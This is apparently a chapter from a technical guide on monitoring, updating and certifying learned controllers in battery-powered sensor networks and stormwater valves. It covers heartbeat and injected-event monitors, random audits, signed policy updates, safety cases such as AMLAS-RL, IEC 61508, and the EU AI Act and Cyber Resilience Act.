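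### When no safe action is left

A shield's list of permitted actions can be empty, for example when a storm exceeds the model's limits or the node restarts in a state the designer never expected. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then permits the actions with the lowest risk. In the tank, this means opening the valve, and for a node with a nearly flat battery it probably means deep sleep. The designer should test these cases too, because software that receives an empty list may crash or keep the last setting.

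If the valve sticks shut with 68 cubic metres in the tank, heavy rain will fill the remaining space in just over three hours. A repair crew that needs six hours to arrive would have to get the alarm when the tank holds 40 cubic metres, while the shield still allows the valve to stay closed and there is no sign of a fault. The device could find the fault earlier by briefly opening the valve every dry day and checking that the water level falls.

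## How are installed controllers watched and updated?

When a wildlife recorder reports no bird calls, the forest may be quiet, the recorder may be broken, or its policy may be keeping it asleep. Operators tell these cases apart with monitors, which are programs that watch a running system, and they usually need more than one.

### Four checks on a silent node

The simplest monitor checks for heartbeats, short messages that a node sends at fixed intervals whether or not it has anything to report. Another monitor compares the node with its neighbours. An injected test event is an artificial reading, such as a recorded call, given to the node to see whether a report reaches the operator. A random audit wakes the node at a time its policy did not choose and takes a real measurement.

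| Cause of the silence | Heartbeat | Neighbours | Injected call | Random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet forest | Arrives | Hear nothing | Reported | Find nothing |
| Dead radio or battery | Missing | Hear any calls | Not reported | No results arrive |
| Dead microphone | Arrives | Hear calls | Reported | Find nothing |
| Policy sleeps through the calls | Arrives | Hear calls, if awake | Reported, if the test wakes the node | Find calls |

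An injected call bypasses the microphone, so only a comparison with neighbouring sensors can show whether a silent sensor has a dead microphone or the forest is quiet. But neighbours that run the same policy may all be asleep during the same calls, and then only the audits reveal the missed calls.

### Injected events on a live network

Wu, Kapitanova and colleagues (2010), in *Run Time Assurance of Application-Level Requirements in Wireless Sensor Networks*, built a system that regularly tests whether a fire-detection network can still detect a fire. John Stankovic, who later worked with Fairbairn, was one of the researchers. The system works like this:

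1. The developer describes the application as a diagram of states and transitions. A program turns this description into both the nodes' code and a set of tests.
2. The gateway sends the nodes artificial readings and a start time.
3. At that time, the nodes read from "virtual sensors", which are memory buffers holding the artificial readings.
4. The readings pass through the ordinary code and radio links, with a test number that distinguishes them from a real fire.
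5. The gateway compares the resulting reports with the expected ones.

Testing every combination of readings would take far too long. For a rule such as "the value is above 27", the program therefore tests one value on each side of the limit. It also tests each room separately and treats the nodes in a room as equivalent. With eight rooms, five nodes per room and five rules per node, treating the nodes as equivalent reduces the number of tests from about 268 million to 256. A neural network has no such list of rules, so a tester would have to choose readings another way, perhaps from the requirements or from counterexamples that a verifier found.

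Wu and colleagues tried this on 20 nodes and a base station, using light sensors in place of temperature sensors and a flashlight in place of fire. They compared it with a heartbeat monitor in 20-minute runs and assumed that someone repaired failed nodes at once. The event tests led to 70 percent fewer repairs on average and used 33 percent fewer messages. Most of the reduction in repairs came from having spare nodes, since a room with ten nodes can still detect a fire after losing a few.

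When nodes died, the event tests and the heartbeat monitor let through about the same number of missed fires. When the researchers instead moved nodes into neighbouring rooms, the event tests let through 75 percent fewer missed fires than the heartbeat monitor, which detected no fault because the moved nodes kept sending heartbeats. A learned policy that puts a node to sleep at the wrong times causes a similar failure, because the node has not died but does not detect what it should.

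There is a price for repairing a room only after it fails a test. Fairbairn and colleagues dropped the assumption of instant repair and measured the time at risk, during which a room can't detect a fire. Their own method also injects events, but it requests maintenance when the number of working nodes in a room falls to a chosen minimum. They used 12 nodes in four rooms and covered half a year of operation, first in simulation and then on real nodes running 800 times faster than normal. In this table, the time at risk with Wu and colleagues' method counts as 100:

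| Monitor | Time at risk, simulated | Maintenance requests, simulated | Time at risk, real nodes | Maintenance requests, real nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.2 | 58 | 37 | 72 |
| Wu and colleagues' event tests | 100 | 16 | 100 | 52 |
| Fairbairn and colleagues' method | 28 | 23 | 49 | 65 |

Heartbeats give the best protection here but require the most visits. An operator who can reach the nodes easily might well prefer them.

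Fairbairn and colleagues also inject impossible temperatures to check that a node rejects them. In an experiment with faulty sensors, their method produced 7 false fire reports, while each of the other two methods produced more than 120,000. To test the monitor itself, the nodes occasionally stop all tests on purpose. The monitor has failed if this does not raise an alarm on the operator's console.

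A test that wakes the node before injecting an event can fail to reveal a bad sleep schedule. A tester can avoid this by leaving the schedule alone and placing a 3-second artificial bird call in the virtual sensor at a random time. If the node sleeps through the call, it counts as missed. A hundred such calls would give a fair estimate of the share of real calls the node misses, even in a month without birds. The controller must exclude these calls from its reward, or a policy that is still learning may adapt to the tests.

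### Random audits

Artificial calls can't show how common real ones are, but audits at random times can set an upper limit. Suppose the recorder's owner schedules 180 such audits over 30 days and none finds a call. By the 3/n rule used earlier for rare failures, we can be 95 percent confident that calls filled at most 3/180, or about 1.7 percent, of that period.

That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because 1.7 percent of 30 days is 12 hours, enough for 14,400 calls of 3 seconds each. Calls also filled 1.7 percent of the time in the example where Terracorder's reward made the recorder sleep for half an hour at a time. The audits would reliably expose a policy that sleeps through constant birdsong, but they could easily miss a moderate loss.

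The limit is also an average over the whole day. Only seven or eight of the 180 audits fall between 6 and 7 a.m., so calls could fill about a third of that hour without any audit finding one. An owner who cares mainly about the dawn chorus would do better to run all 180 audits in that hour, six each morning.

Audits are a poor way to find rare, brief events. If ten overloaded trucks cross a bridge in a month, each taking 10 seconds, 180 one-minute audits have only about a 5 percent chance of catching any of them. A sensor that stays on and triggers the others would be much better.

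The energy an audit uses depends on how long a useful measurement takes. Terracorder needs a tenth of a second of sound, so six audits a day use about 0.005 milliampere-hours, not counting the energy needed to start up, compared with 2.4 milliampere-hours a day for sleeping. On a Jindo Bridge node, six one-minute measurements a day use about 0.043 watt-hours. That is 4 percent of the daily consumption of a node that is awake 10 percent of the time, but more than four times what a node uses in a day of deep sleep.

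The calculation assumes independent audits. If the owner picks each audit time separately and at random from the whole month, the limit holds for that month even when the birds sing in bursts, because the randomness comes from the audit times. The limit fails if all 180 audits take place on one quiet morning, or if the node skips audits when its battery is low, since dark days may differ from bright ones. A clean record for May is also weak evidence about June. If the detector misses one call in five, the limit rises to 2.1 percent.

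### Inputs that no longer resemble the training data

A monitor can also check whether the policy is receiving inputs that were absent from its training. The building sensors of Fraternali and colleagues use a table with 200 states, so a 25-byte record, with one bit per state, can mark which states occurred in training. The node can then count how often it makes a decision in an unmarked state.

Policies with many inputs need a cruder check. A gateway could store the lowest and highest training value of each of Dimmer's 31 inputs and report any value outside these ranges. This would miss combinations of inputs that did not occur in training if each value was within its own range.

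A slow change may never push a measurement out of its range, so it helps to add up small differences over time. Suppose a forest network lost 5 percent of its packets on average during training. Each day, the monitor subtracts 7 from the percentage of packets lost and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 20. If growing leaves raise the loss to 10 percent, the total grows by 3 a day and the alarm comes on the seventh day. A single day with a 25 percent loss only raises the total from zero to 18, and the total falls again once the loss returns to normal.

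A controller can make good decisions on unfamiliar inputs and bad ones on familiar inputs. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, points out that the relationship between inputs and correct answers can change too. When a solar panel gets dirty, for example, the light sensor gives the same readings as before, but the battery gains less charge. To detect this, the node has to compare the battery's actual gain in charge with the predicted gain.

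### Alarms from incomplete evidence

A missing heartbeat may mean a dead node or just a lost message. A hidden Markov model describes this kind of uncertainty. It is a Markov chain whose states the monitor can't observe directly and has to estimate from what it does observe.

Suppose a node sends a heartbeat every hour. While it works, 80.9 percent of its heartbeats arrive, and it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in any hour. Let p be the probability that the node is already dead. If the next heartbeat is missing, the new probability p′ is:

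d = p + (1 − p) / 20,000

p′ = d / [ d + 0.191 × (1 − d) ]

Here d allows for the node dying during the past hour. A dead node always misses its heartbeat, while a working one misses it 19.1 percent of the time. Whenever a heartbeat arrives, p returns to zero. For a network of 112 such nodes, about four of which die each month, the results are:

| Heartbeats missed in a row | Probability that the node is dead | False alarms a month, if the alarm comes at this point |
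|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 455 |
| 4 | 4% | 87 |
| 5 | 20% | 17 |
| 6 | 56% | 3 |
| 7 | 87% | 0.6 |

Waiting for a sixth miss seems sensible for most purposes, but the operator then learns of a failure about six hours late. To meet the two-hour requirement in the earlier example with similar confidence, the node would have to send a heartbeat about every 17 minutes, three and a half times as often. If a node is in a poor location and only 48 percent of its messages arrive, the operator would need to wait for 15 misses instead of six. If many nodes stop reporting at the same time, the operator should check the gateway first.

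A monitor that raises an alarm after six misses is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as observations come in. This monitor has seven states, one for each count from zero to six misses. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) describes how to generate such automata and prove them correct. In its introductory example, a car's sensor reports a dry or icy road but can't distinguish ice from having left the road. After a dry reading, one icy reading means a 10 percent risk that the car is off the road, and two in a row mean a 59 percent risk. If the alarm threshold is 25 percent, a correct monitor raises the alarm at the second icy reading.

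For larger problems, a learning program proposes an automaton as the monitor, and a verifier searches all sequences of observations up to a chosen length for a missed or false alarm. The verifier returns any mistake to the learning program as a correction. In one benchmark, the verifier took about six seconds to rule out missed alarms on about 10²² possible sequences. The monitor in that benchmark has 31 states and 72 possible observations, so its table would take 2.2 kB at one byte per entry. When van der Maas and Junges used up to 100,000 random tests instead of the verifier, 6 of 38 monitors missed alarms.

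The proofs cover only short histories. Checking a model with just three states over 25 steps took about 20 minutes, and with hourly heartbeats, 25 steps is about a day. The proofs also assume that the model's probabilities are right. If the real delivery rate falls in spring, a monitor proved correct will start to raise too many false alarms. None of van der Maas and Junges's benchmarks was a sensor network.

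### Doubtful sensors

In a University of Glasgow thesis, *Formal Verification of Safety-Critical Systems with Uncertainty for Industry 4.0 Applications*, Xin (2025) updates a model's probabilities when a sensor seems faulty. A program compares each sensor's readings with its past behaviour and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, on a machine tool, the program treated a sensor as stuck if its readings did not vary for 30 seconds, and as intermittent if more than half its readings were missing. It also measured drift, a persistent trend away from normal values. A probabilistic model checker then used the scores to recalculate the machine's chance of failure.

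For the doors of a passenger lift, the combined score is 0.6 times the magnetometer's score plus 0.4 times the accelerometer's. If the sensors' scores were 0.2 and 0.95 respectively, the combined score would be 0.5. The model would then halve the probability of every normal door movement and assign the other half to a state for minor failures. It therefore treats doubt about a sensor as a chance that the lift itself misbehaves. This is questionable for a lift whose sensors only monitor it, but more reasonable for a valve whose controller acts on the readings.

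In an experiment with two painting robots, the calculated risk of failure over 20 days was:

| Situation | Confidence in the sensors | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust in every sensor | 1 | 1.25% |
| Ordinary operation | 0.88–0.90 | 9–11% |
| Readings shifted by 10% | about 0.80 | 15–18% |
| One robot's arm blocked | 0.67 | 36% |
| Faulty firmware that misread large numbers | 0.38 | 79% |

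The order is sensible, and the faulty firmware did stop the experiment early. But the percentages depend on weights chosen by experts and have little evidence to show that they match real failure rates. The lift did not fail during two months of monitoring, so there was no lift failure to compare with the predictions. A network operator could use such scores to decide which node to visit first, but a score of 10 percent is not a measured risk.

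The rule for stuck sensors can also flag a working sensor whose reading stays constant. Xin applied the rule to the lift only when the lift was not idle, since a constant reading is normal at rest. A soil-moisture sensor might give the same reading for days without being broken.

### Where monitors should run

A failed node can't report its failure, so the gateway has to run a heartbeat monitor, and a server has to monitor the gateway in turn. If the policy runs on the node, its inputs should be checked there too, because sending them all would use too much radio time. The node can add a few bytes to a daily heartbeat to report its hours awake, lowest charge, audit results and number of unfamiliar decisions. The server can then compare these figures across seasons and sites.

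Memory limits what a node can check. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the event tests raised a node's working memory use from 898 to 3,386 bytes, about a third of the 10 kB on a node like Dimmer's. A heartbeat monitor needed only 1,280 bytes. During a test, the nodes stop reading their real sensors unless the operator chooses otherwise, so the tests should be short.

An analysis can also finish too late to be useful. In *Keeping Intelligence under Control*, Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi (2018) propose a monitor that predicts violations and corrects the reward while a controller is learning. They warn that the environment may change so much during a slow analysis that the result no longer applies. They report no experiments, but brief interference illustrates the problem. If it lasts only seconds and a server needs a minute to detect it, the server can help explain the lost packets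 but not prevent the losses.

### Controllers that keep learning

Monitoring may show that the policy no longer suits its surroundings. If the node then learns a new one, the earlier proofs and tests no longer describe what is running. The works that Pavan and colleagues survey mostly concern classifiers, which learn from examples with known answers, rather than reinforcement learning. Their three situations are still useful for controllers:

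- Conditions change once, at installation. The device adapts to its site and can then freeze what it has learned, so the operator has to check each node's policy only once.
- Conditions keep changing and old knowledge loses its value, as when a sensor slowly drifts out of calibration.
- New conditions arrive but old ones still matter. The device has to learn without forgetting.

An outdoor node faces the last of these, because winter returns every year. It is also the hardest to handle on small hardware, since the device usually has to store old examples and retrain on them. Pavan and colleagues found only one such method running on a standard microcontroller. The other methods whose hardware was reported ran on more powerful multi-core chips.

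Because the final model doesn't exist until the device has learned it, researchers usually test the learning method on recorded data instead. To detect forgetting, they keep a separate test for each set of conditions and repeat the old tests after the device has learned something new. Checks on successive versions of Pensieve showed that retraining can undo good behaviour, so an operator could test a controller in the same way. A policy retrained in spring would then have to pass the winter tests before it replaced the old one.

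Missing information limits both kinds of learning. Few classifiers in the field receive the correct answers, and a recorder receives no reward or penalty for calls it missed while in sleep mode. Audits can supply some of this information, but if the controller also learns from them, the operator needs separate audits to judge the result.

Retraining less often makes checking easier. If 60 nodes each learn a new policy every night, someone has to verify 21,900 policies a year, compared with 720 if the nodes retrain monthly. Some of the surveyed methods start learning only when accuracy drops or a detector signals a change.

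Another option is to prove in advance that every policy the node could learn is acceptable. The invented battery policy from earlier doubles the node's waking time when the morning charge is at least 6 Wh. Suppose the node may adjust only this threshold. If it receives at least 1.1 Wh of sunlight a day, then by the same arithmetic the charge stays above the 1.11 Wh limit for any threshold of 3 Wh or more. The node could therefore change the threshold every night within that range without a new proof. If it also had to withstand three dark days after a spell of normal weather, the threshold would have to be at least about 5.3 Wh.

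Experiments need limits as well. If a Jindo Bridge node experiments by measuring for three hours, it uses 1.28 Wh, more than it uses in a day when awake 10 percent of the time. Three dark days at 10 percent awake would use another 3.09 Wh. The code around the policy should therefore allow the experiment only when the battery holds at least 5.5 Wh. It can also limit the number of experiments per day and, as Dimmer does, let only one node experiment at a time. The controller of a valve above a street should never experiment with unsafe actions.

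### Remote updates

Training on a server lets the operator check a new policy before any node uses it. Sending it out is a risk of its own, though. A reboot command put the volcano network out of action for three days, and the program for distributing updates probably drained the potato network's first batteries. A careful update would go through these steps:

1. Repeat the proofs and tests on the exact numbers the node will use, after quantisation. If a proof fails or remains undecided, keep the old policy.
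2. Sign the file. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the node checks it with a matching public key.
3. Send the file in pieces while the old policy keeps running. The node stores the new one separately and checks that it is complete, correctly signed and meant for this type of node.
4. Switch a few nodes over and watch them before continuing with the rest.
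5. Return to the old policy automatically if the new one crashes, drains the battery too fast or fails to reach the gateway within a set time.

A signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the policy is good. It is more useful if the operator signs only files that have passed verification. The signature should also cover the version number and the settings that scale the sensor readings. Nodes should reject old versions unless the operator authorises them, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a signed policy with a known flaw.

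Replacing only the policy requires sending less data than replacing all the software, and any proofs about the surrounding code remain valid. Dimmer's neural network would fit into 22 packets of 100 bytes, while the fire-detection program of Wu and colleagues would need about 250. At a delivery rate of 80.9 percent, the chance that all 22 packets arrive at the first attempt is only about 1 percent, so the node has to request the missing ones. The node should also include its policy's version number in its heartbeats so that the operator knows which policy it is running.

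The first group of nodes to receive an update should include different batteries, radio conditions and amounts of sunlight, and someone should be able to reach them on foot. A fault that affects every node will show up in the first one, but a fault that affects one node in 20 has only a 40 percent chance of appearing among ten nodes. A 95 percent chance requires 59 nodes. It also matters to wait before updating the rest, because a policy that fails in dark weather can work perfectly for a sunny week.

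During the release, some nodes run the old policy and some the new one. If nodes rely on one another, the operator has to check this mixture too. In the earlier example of two recorders that take turns, suppose A listens from 5 to 6 and B from 6 to 7, and an update swaps their hours. If only A receives it, both recorders listen from 6 to 7 and neither listens from 5 to 6.

Going back to the old policy doesn't restore the energy that the new one has used. Suppose a faulty update leaves a node with 3 Wh, and the node returns to the invented battery policy, whose original proof covers morning charges of 5.05 Wh or more. The proof wouldn't apply until the node had recharged to that level, which could take about a month in dull weather, as it could after a dark spell. The node should therefore switch back automatically while its charge is still above 5.05 Wh, or the designer should extend the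 proof to lower starting charges before sending the update.

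## What do safety cases, standards and laws ask for?

An operator with proofs, test results and a monitoring plan still has to convince others, such as a town council or an insurer, that together these show the system is safe. Engineers in many hazardous industries do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

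A safety case begins with a main claim that someone could dispute, such as "the pond will not overflow". It then gives an argument for why several smaller claims together imply the main one, and evidence for each smaller claim. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, but a table is enough for a small system.

### A case for one valve

In the invented 100-cubic-metre tank used earlier to explain shields, for example, a learned policy holds water back so that dirt can settle. A shield opens the valve whenever the measured level is above 63 cubic metres, and a separate float switch can open it at 76.

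The main claim is that the tank will not overflow into the street in a given year. It holds if all five of these smaller claims do:

| Claim | Evidence | Highest chance of failing in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Within the rain limits, opening above 63 prevents an overflow | Proof about the model | close to 0 |
| Rain stays within the limits (10 m³ an hour, 12-hour showers, 6 dry hours between them) | 20 years of records with no exception | 14% |
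| The level reading is at most 5 m³ too low, or the float switch works | Regular calibration and tests | 1% |
| The valve opens fully and releases 8 m³ an hour | A short test opening every dry day | 2% |
| The device applies the rule every hour | Tests of the compiled program on every possible reading, and a timer that restarts it | 0.1% |

The last three percentages are invented. The column adds up to about 17 percent, which is an upper limit on the chance of an overflow even if the failures are related.

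Rain is clearly the largest risk, so a better valve would hardly change the total. By the method used earlier for rare failures, twenty years without an excessive storm is compatible with a yearly chance of such a storm of up to 14 percent. Sixty years without one would reduce that figure to about 5 percent. The designer could instead allow for longer showers, but the system would then store much less water. A spillway that leads excess water away from the street may be the best answer, since it also works in storms that nobody planned for.

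The learned policy isn't in the table because the shield can overrule it, so the safety case needs no claim about the policy's weights. Evidence that the policy lets more dirt settle belongs in a separate argument about whether the policy is worth using. Without the shield, the safety case would need to claim that the policy opens the valve in time in every permitted storm. Supporting that claim would take either a closed-loop proof or thousands of simulated storms with a reason to trust the simulator.

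Someone has to check that the safety case makes the right main claim. A complete case would also limit the flow into the stream below, which the first study of the Danish pond did not require. The operator has to reopen the case when an assumption changes, for example when a new housing estate sends more than 10 cubic metres an hour into the tank.

### AMLAS and its extension to reinforcement learning

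If the policy can't be kept out of the safety argument, engineers need a way to build a case for the policy itself. AMLAS divides this work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. Translate them into requirements that its developers can use.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it.
6. Test it as part of the whole system.

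Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the final argument, following a standard pattern. If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which builds a complete safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence the process requires.

AMLAS assumes that the model learns from a fixed set of examples, which reinforcement learning usually doesn't have. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the process into AMLAS-RL. Instead of data sets, the third stage produces three plans: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for a separate verification team. The developers don't see the verification plan while they work. Data requirements also apply to the simulator, which has to match the real environment and cover enough of it.

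Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The results were:

| Check | Runs | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | | at least 60% | at most 20 steps in any run | at most 10% |
| Developers' tests | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
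| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the verification team started it close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the third stage. The same kind of targeted test would suit a sensor network, where a team could start every run with a nearly flat battery or a nearly full pond.

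However, the passing results are weaker than they look. With 1,000 runs, a measured success rate of 60.2 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. Showing that a rate of 60.2 percent is above 60 would take about 160,000 runs. The failure near the obstacle is no more certain, since 250 runs give a margin of about 6 points. The limit of 20 steps applies to every run, but the tests report averages, and an average of 15.5 could include many runs well over 20. The model checker doesn't settle these questions, because its probabilities come from another 5,000 runs in the same simulator.

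AMLAS-RL also mostly leaves open the difficult problem of assuring policies that keep learning during use. Imrie and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for such policies by Bragg and Habli (2018), which includes continuous monitoring, safe ways to change the policy, and a safety argument that the operator updates as the system changes. A network that retrains its controllers every night would need something similar.

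### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a danger, as when a float switch opens a valve. The second edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic equipment, was published in 2010 and has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function needed more than once a year, SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Demonstrating SIL 1 by operation alone would take about 34 years without a failure, and SIL 2 would take about 340.

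Those rates are for hardware that fails at random. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead requires developers to follow methods that prevent and find design mistakes. Learned policies fit these methods badly:

- Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no single weight in a neural network fulfils one.
- Testers measure how much of the program their tests have run. A single decision runs nearly every line of a neural network's code, so full coverage means very little.
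- After a change, engineers work out which parts it affects and check those again. Retraining can change every weight.

The 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is a technical report that describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It distinguishes three uses of AI, which at the pond might look like this:

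| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| AI performs the safety function | The policy alone decides when to open the valve |
| A conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls | The policy chooses the setting, but a float switch can open the valve |
| AI helps people develop a safety function | An AI model writes the proof for the shield's firmware |

The float switch is by far the easiest to certify, because the standard's ordinary methods apply to it and the policy can stay outside the safety function. But the policy must not be able to interfere with that function. If the shield and the policy share a microcontroller, a memory error in the policy's code could disable the shield, so the engineer has to show that the two are properly separated. Wiring the switch directly to the valve avoids most of that work.

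A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation under the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The Part 1 project began in May 2024. The comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and Part 3 does not seem to have been published by December. An engineer who wants to put a learned policy inside a safety function therefore still has to negotiate much of the evidence with the certifier.

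### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its heaviest duties for AI systems to those it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the high-risk duties.

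Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. But a supplier can't avoid the duties just by describing a valve controller as an optimiser, because another new paragraph covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

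The pond controller could well be a safety component under this definition, but it isn't necessarily high-risk, because a stormwater pond doesn't supply water to anyone. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples that accompanies its draft guidelines, includes systems that act as pressure sensors in drinking-water networks, systems that predict sewage overflow affecting drinking water, and systems that link water levels to lock management for road traffic, for instance when there is a risk of flooding. None of the examples is a stormwater pond. A pond controller might qualify through road traffic if it is meant to keep a main road from flooding, but it might not qualify if it protects a row of gardens.

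An older explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes safety components as protecting infrastructure directly but not being necessary for it to function. That fits an alarm or a shield better than the controller that runs the valve every day. The new definition suggests that the controller is covered, since it includes parts whose failure is dangerous. Until the final guidelines or a court resolves this, an operator would be wise to assume that a valve controller capable of flooding a road is covered.

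Bridge monitoring could also qualify. The Commission's examples include AI that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, because a missed object could lead to a collapse. They exclude predictive maintenance when it is only one of several precautions. A policy like the one simulated for the Jindo Bridge only decides which nodes stay awake, but if traffic control relied on those nodes to detect overloaded trucks, a bad schedule could prevent a warning.

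Equipment sold as a product can also be classed as high-risk as a safety component under EU product law. Certification needed only because of a node's radio no longer counts towards this classification, unless the radio risks affect health and safety. Machinery, which may include some motorised gates, now follows its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

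| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation, with its new definition of a safety component |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: main duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: duties for high-risk systems under product law |
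| 2 August 2030 | AI Act: deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The duties include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, documenting the system and monitoring it after sale. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and further units of the same type and model share the exemption. A supplier that retrains its policies will have to decide whether a new set of weights is a significant change. The exemption is of limited use for stormwater, because many ponds belong to towns, which come under the 2030 deadline.

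Suppliers can follow harmonised standards to gain a legal presumption that they meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have now published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others.

### Security duties for connected devices

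The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. It applies to a commercially sold node or gateway whether its policy controls a microphone or a valve. Manufacturers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

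That period is normally at least five years, or the expected time in use if this is shorter, according to the text of Article 13 that Springlex reproduces. Five years is a long time for a battery-powered node, and the designer should include the energy for radio updates in the battery calculation. If a node can't receive updates by radio, someone may have to visit every bridge cable to fix one flaw. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces non-binding advice from July 2026 on topics including support periods and what counts as a substantial modification.

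The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap only on security. A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But a secure node can still run a policy that holds back too much water.

### Advice for operators of physical equipment

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance rather than law. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US and abroad. Its four principles, as summarised by Cyber Compliance Watch, are to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance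 and testing, and build in safety measures such as human oversight.

The web version of CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* names two risks that apply to a pond. A model of the process may drift over time, as when mud narrows the outlet pipe. A safety process may also be bypassed. For example, a technician might switch off the shield to test the valve and forget to switch it back on. Human oversight is harder to arrange, since nobody will approve a valve setting every hour through the night. An alarm and a manual override seem more realistic, provided the alarm leaves enough time for someone to arrive.

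### A wildlife recorder and a pond valve

The same microcontroller and learning method can lead to very different obligations:

| | Wildlife recorder | Pond valve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result of a bad policy | A lost season of data | A flooded street |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Possibly high-risk, depending on what the pond protects |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies if a company sells the device | Applies if a company sells the device |
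| Functional safety | No safety function | The shield or float switch needs a suitable SIL |
| CISA's advice | Hardly relevant | Directly relevant |

A biologist who runs Terracorder needs only a short document, not 34 pieces of evidence. In a page or two, it could state the expected battery life and the share of calls the recorder may miss, and describe the random audits that check that share. If someone reused the recorder to listen for chainsaws or fires and call out rangers, a missed sound could do much more harm, and the short document would no longer be enough.

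### Does compliance show safety?

Rare failures provide a good argument for process-based methods. Nobody can watch a pond through 3,000 storms before installing a controller, so how developers built it has to count as evidence too. Writing requirements before training makes it harder to adjust them later to fit what the policy does. An independent team is also more likely to look for problems, as the tests near the obstacle showed. The University of York argues in *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* that current standards often lack detail, so new AI products may be unsafe when they reach the market. Better-defined steps would at least give assessors something specific to examine.

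Critics reply that having a safety case doesn't prove that a system is safe. The best-known example is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. People who write a safety case to support a conclusion they already believe are less likely to notice its flaws.

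An assessor who only confirms that a formula and a reward function are on file will miss errors in them, which even careful work can contain. In the article by Imrie and colleagues, the printed formula that should require the vehicle to reach its goal refers to the collision state instead. The printed reward also subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would earn 10 points. Both are almost certainly slips in the write-up, since a vehicle trained on that reward would be unlikely to have avoided the obstacle in more than 92 percent of runs.

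The critics seem right about certificates and the supporters right about independent tests. Evidence matters when it could have turned out badly and stopped the installation. A verification plan with limits fixed in advance meets that standard, and a signed statement that the team followed a process mostly doesn't. In the pond's safety case, such a statement might make the invented figures for the sensor and the valve a little more believable, but it wouldn't change the 14 percent for rain. Ten more years of records without an excessive storm would lower that to about 10 percent.
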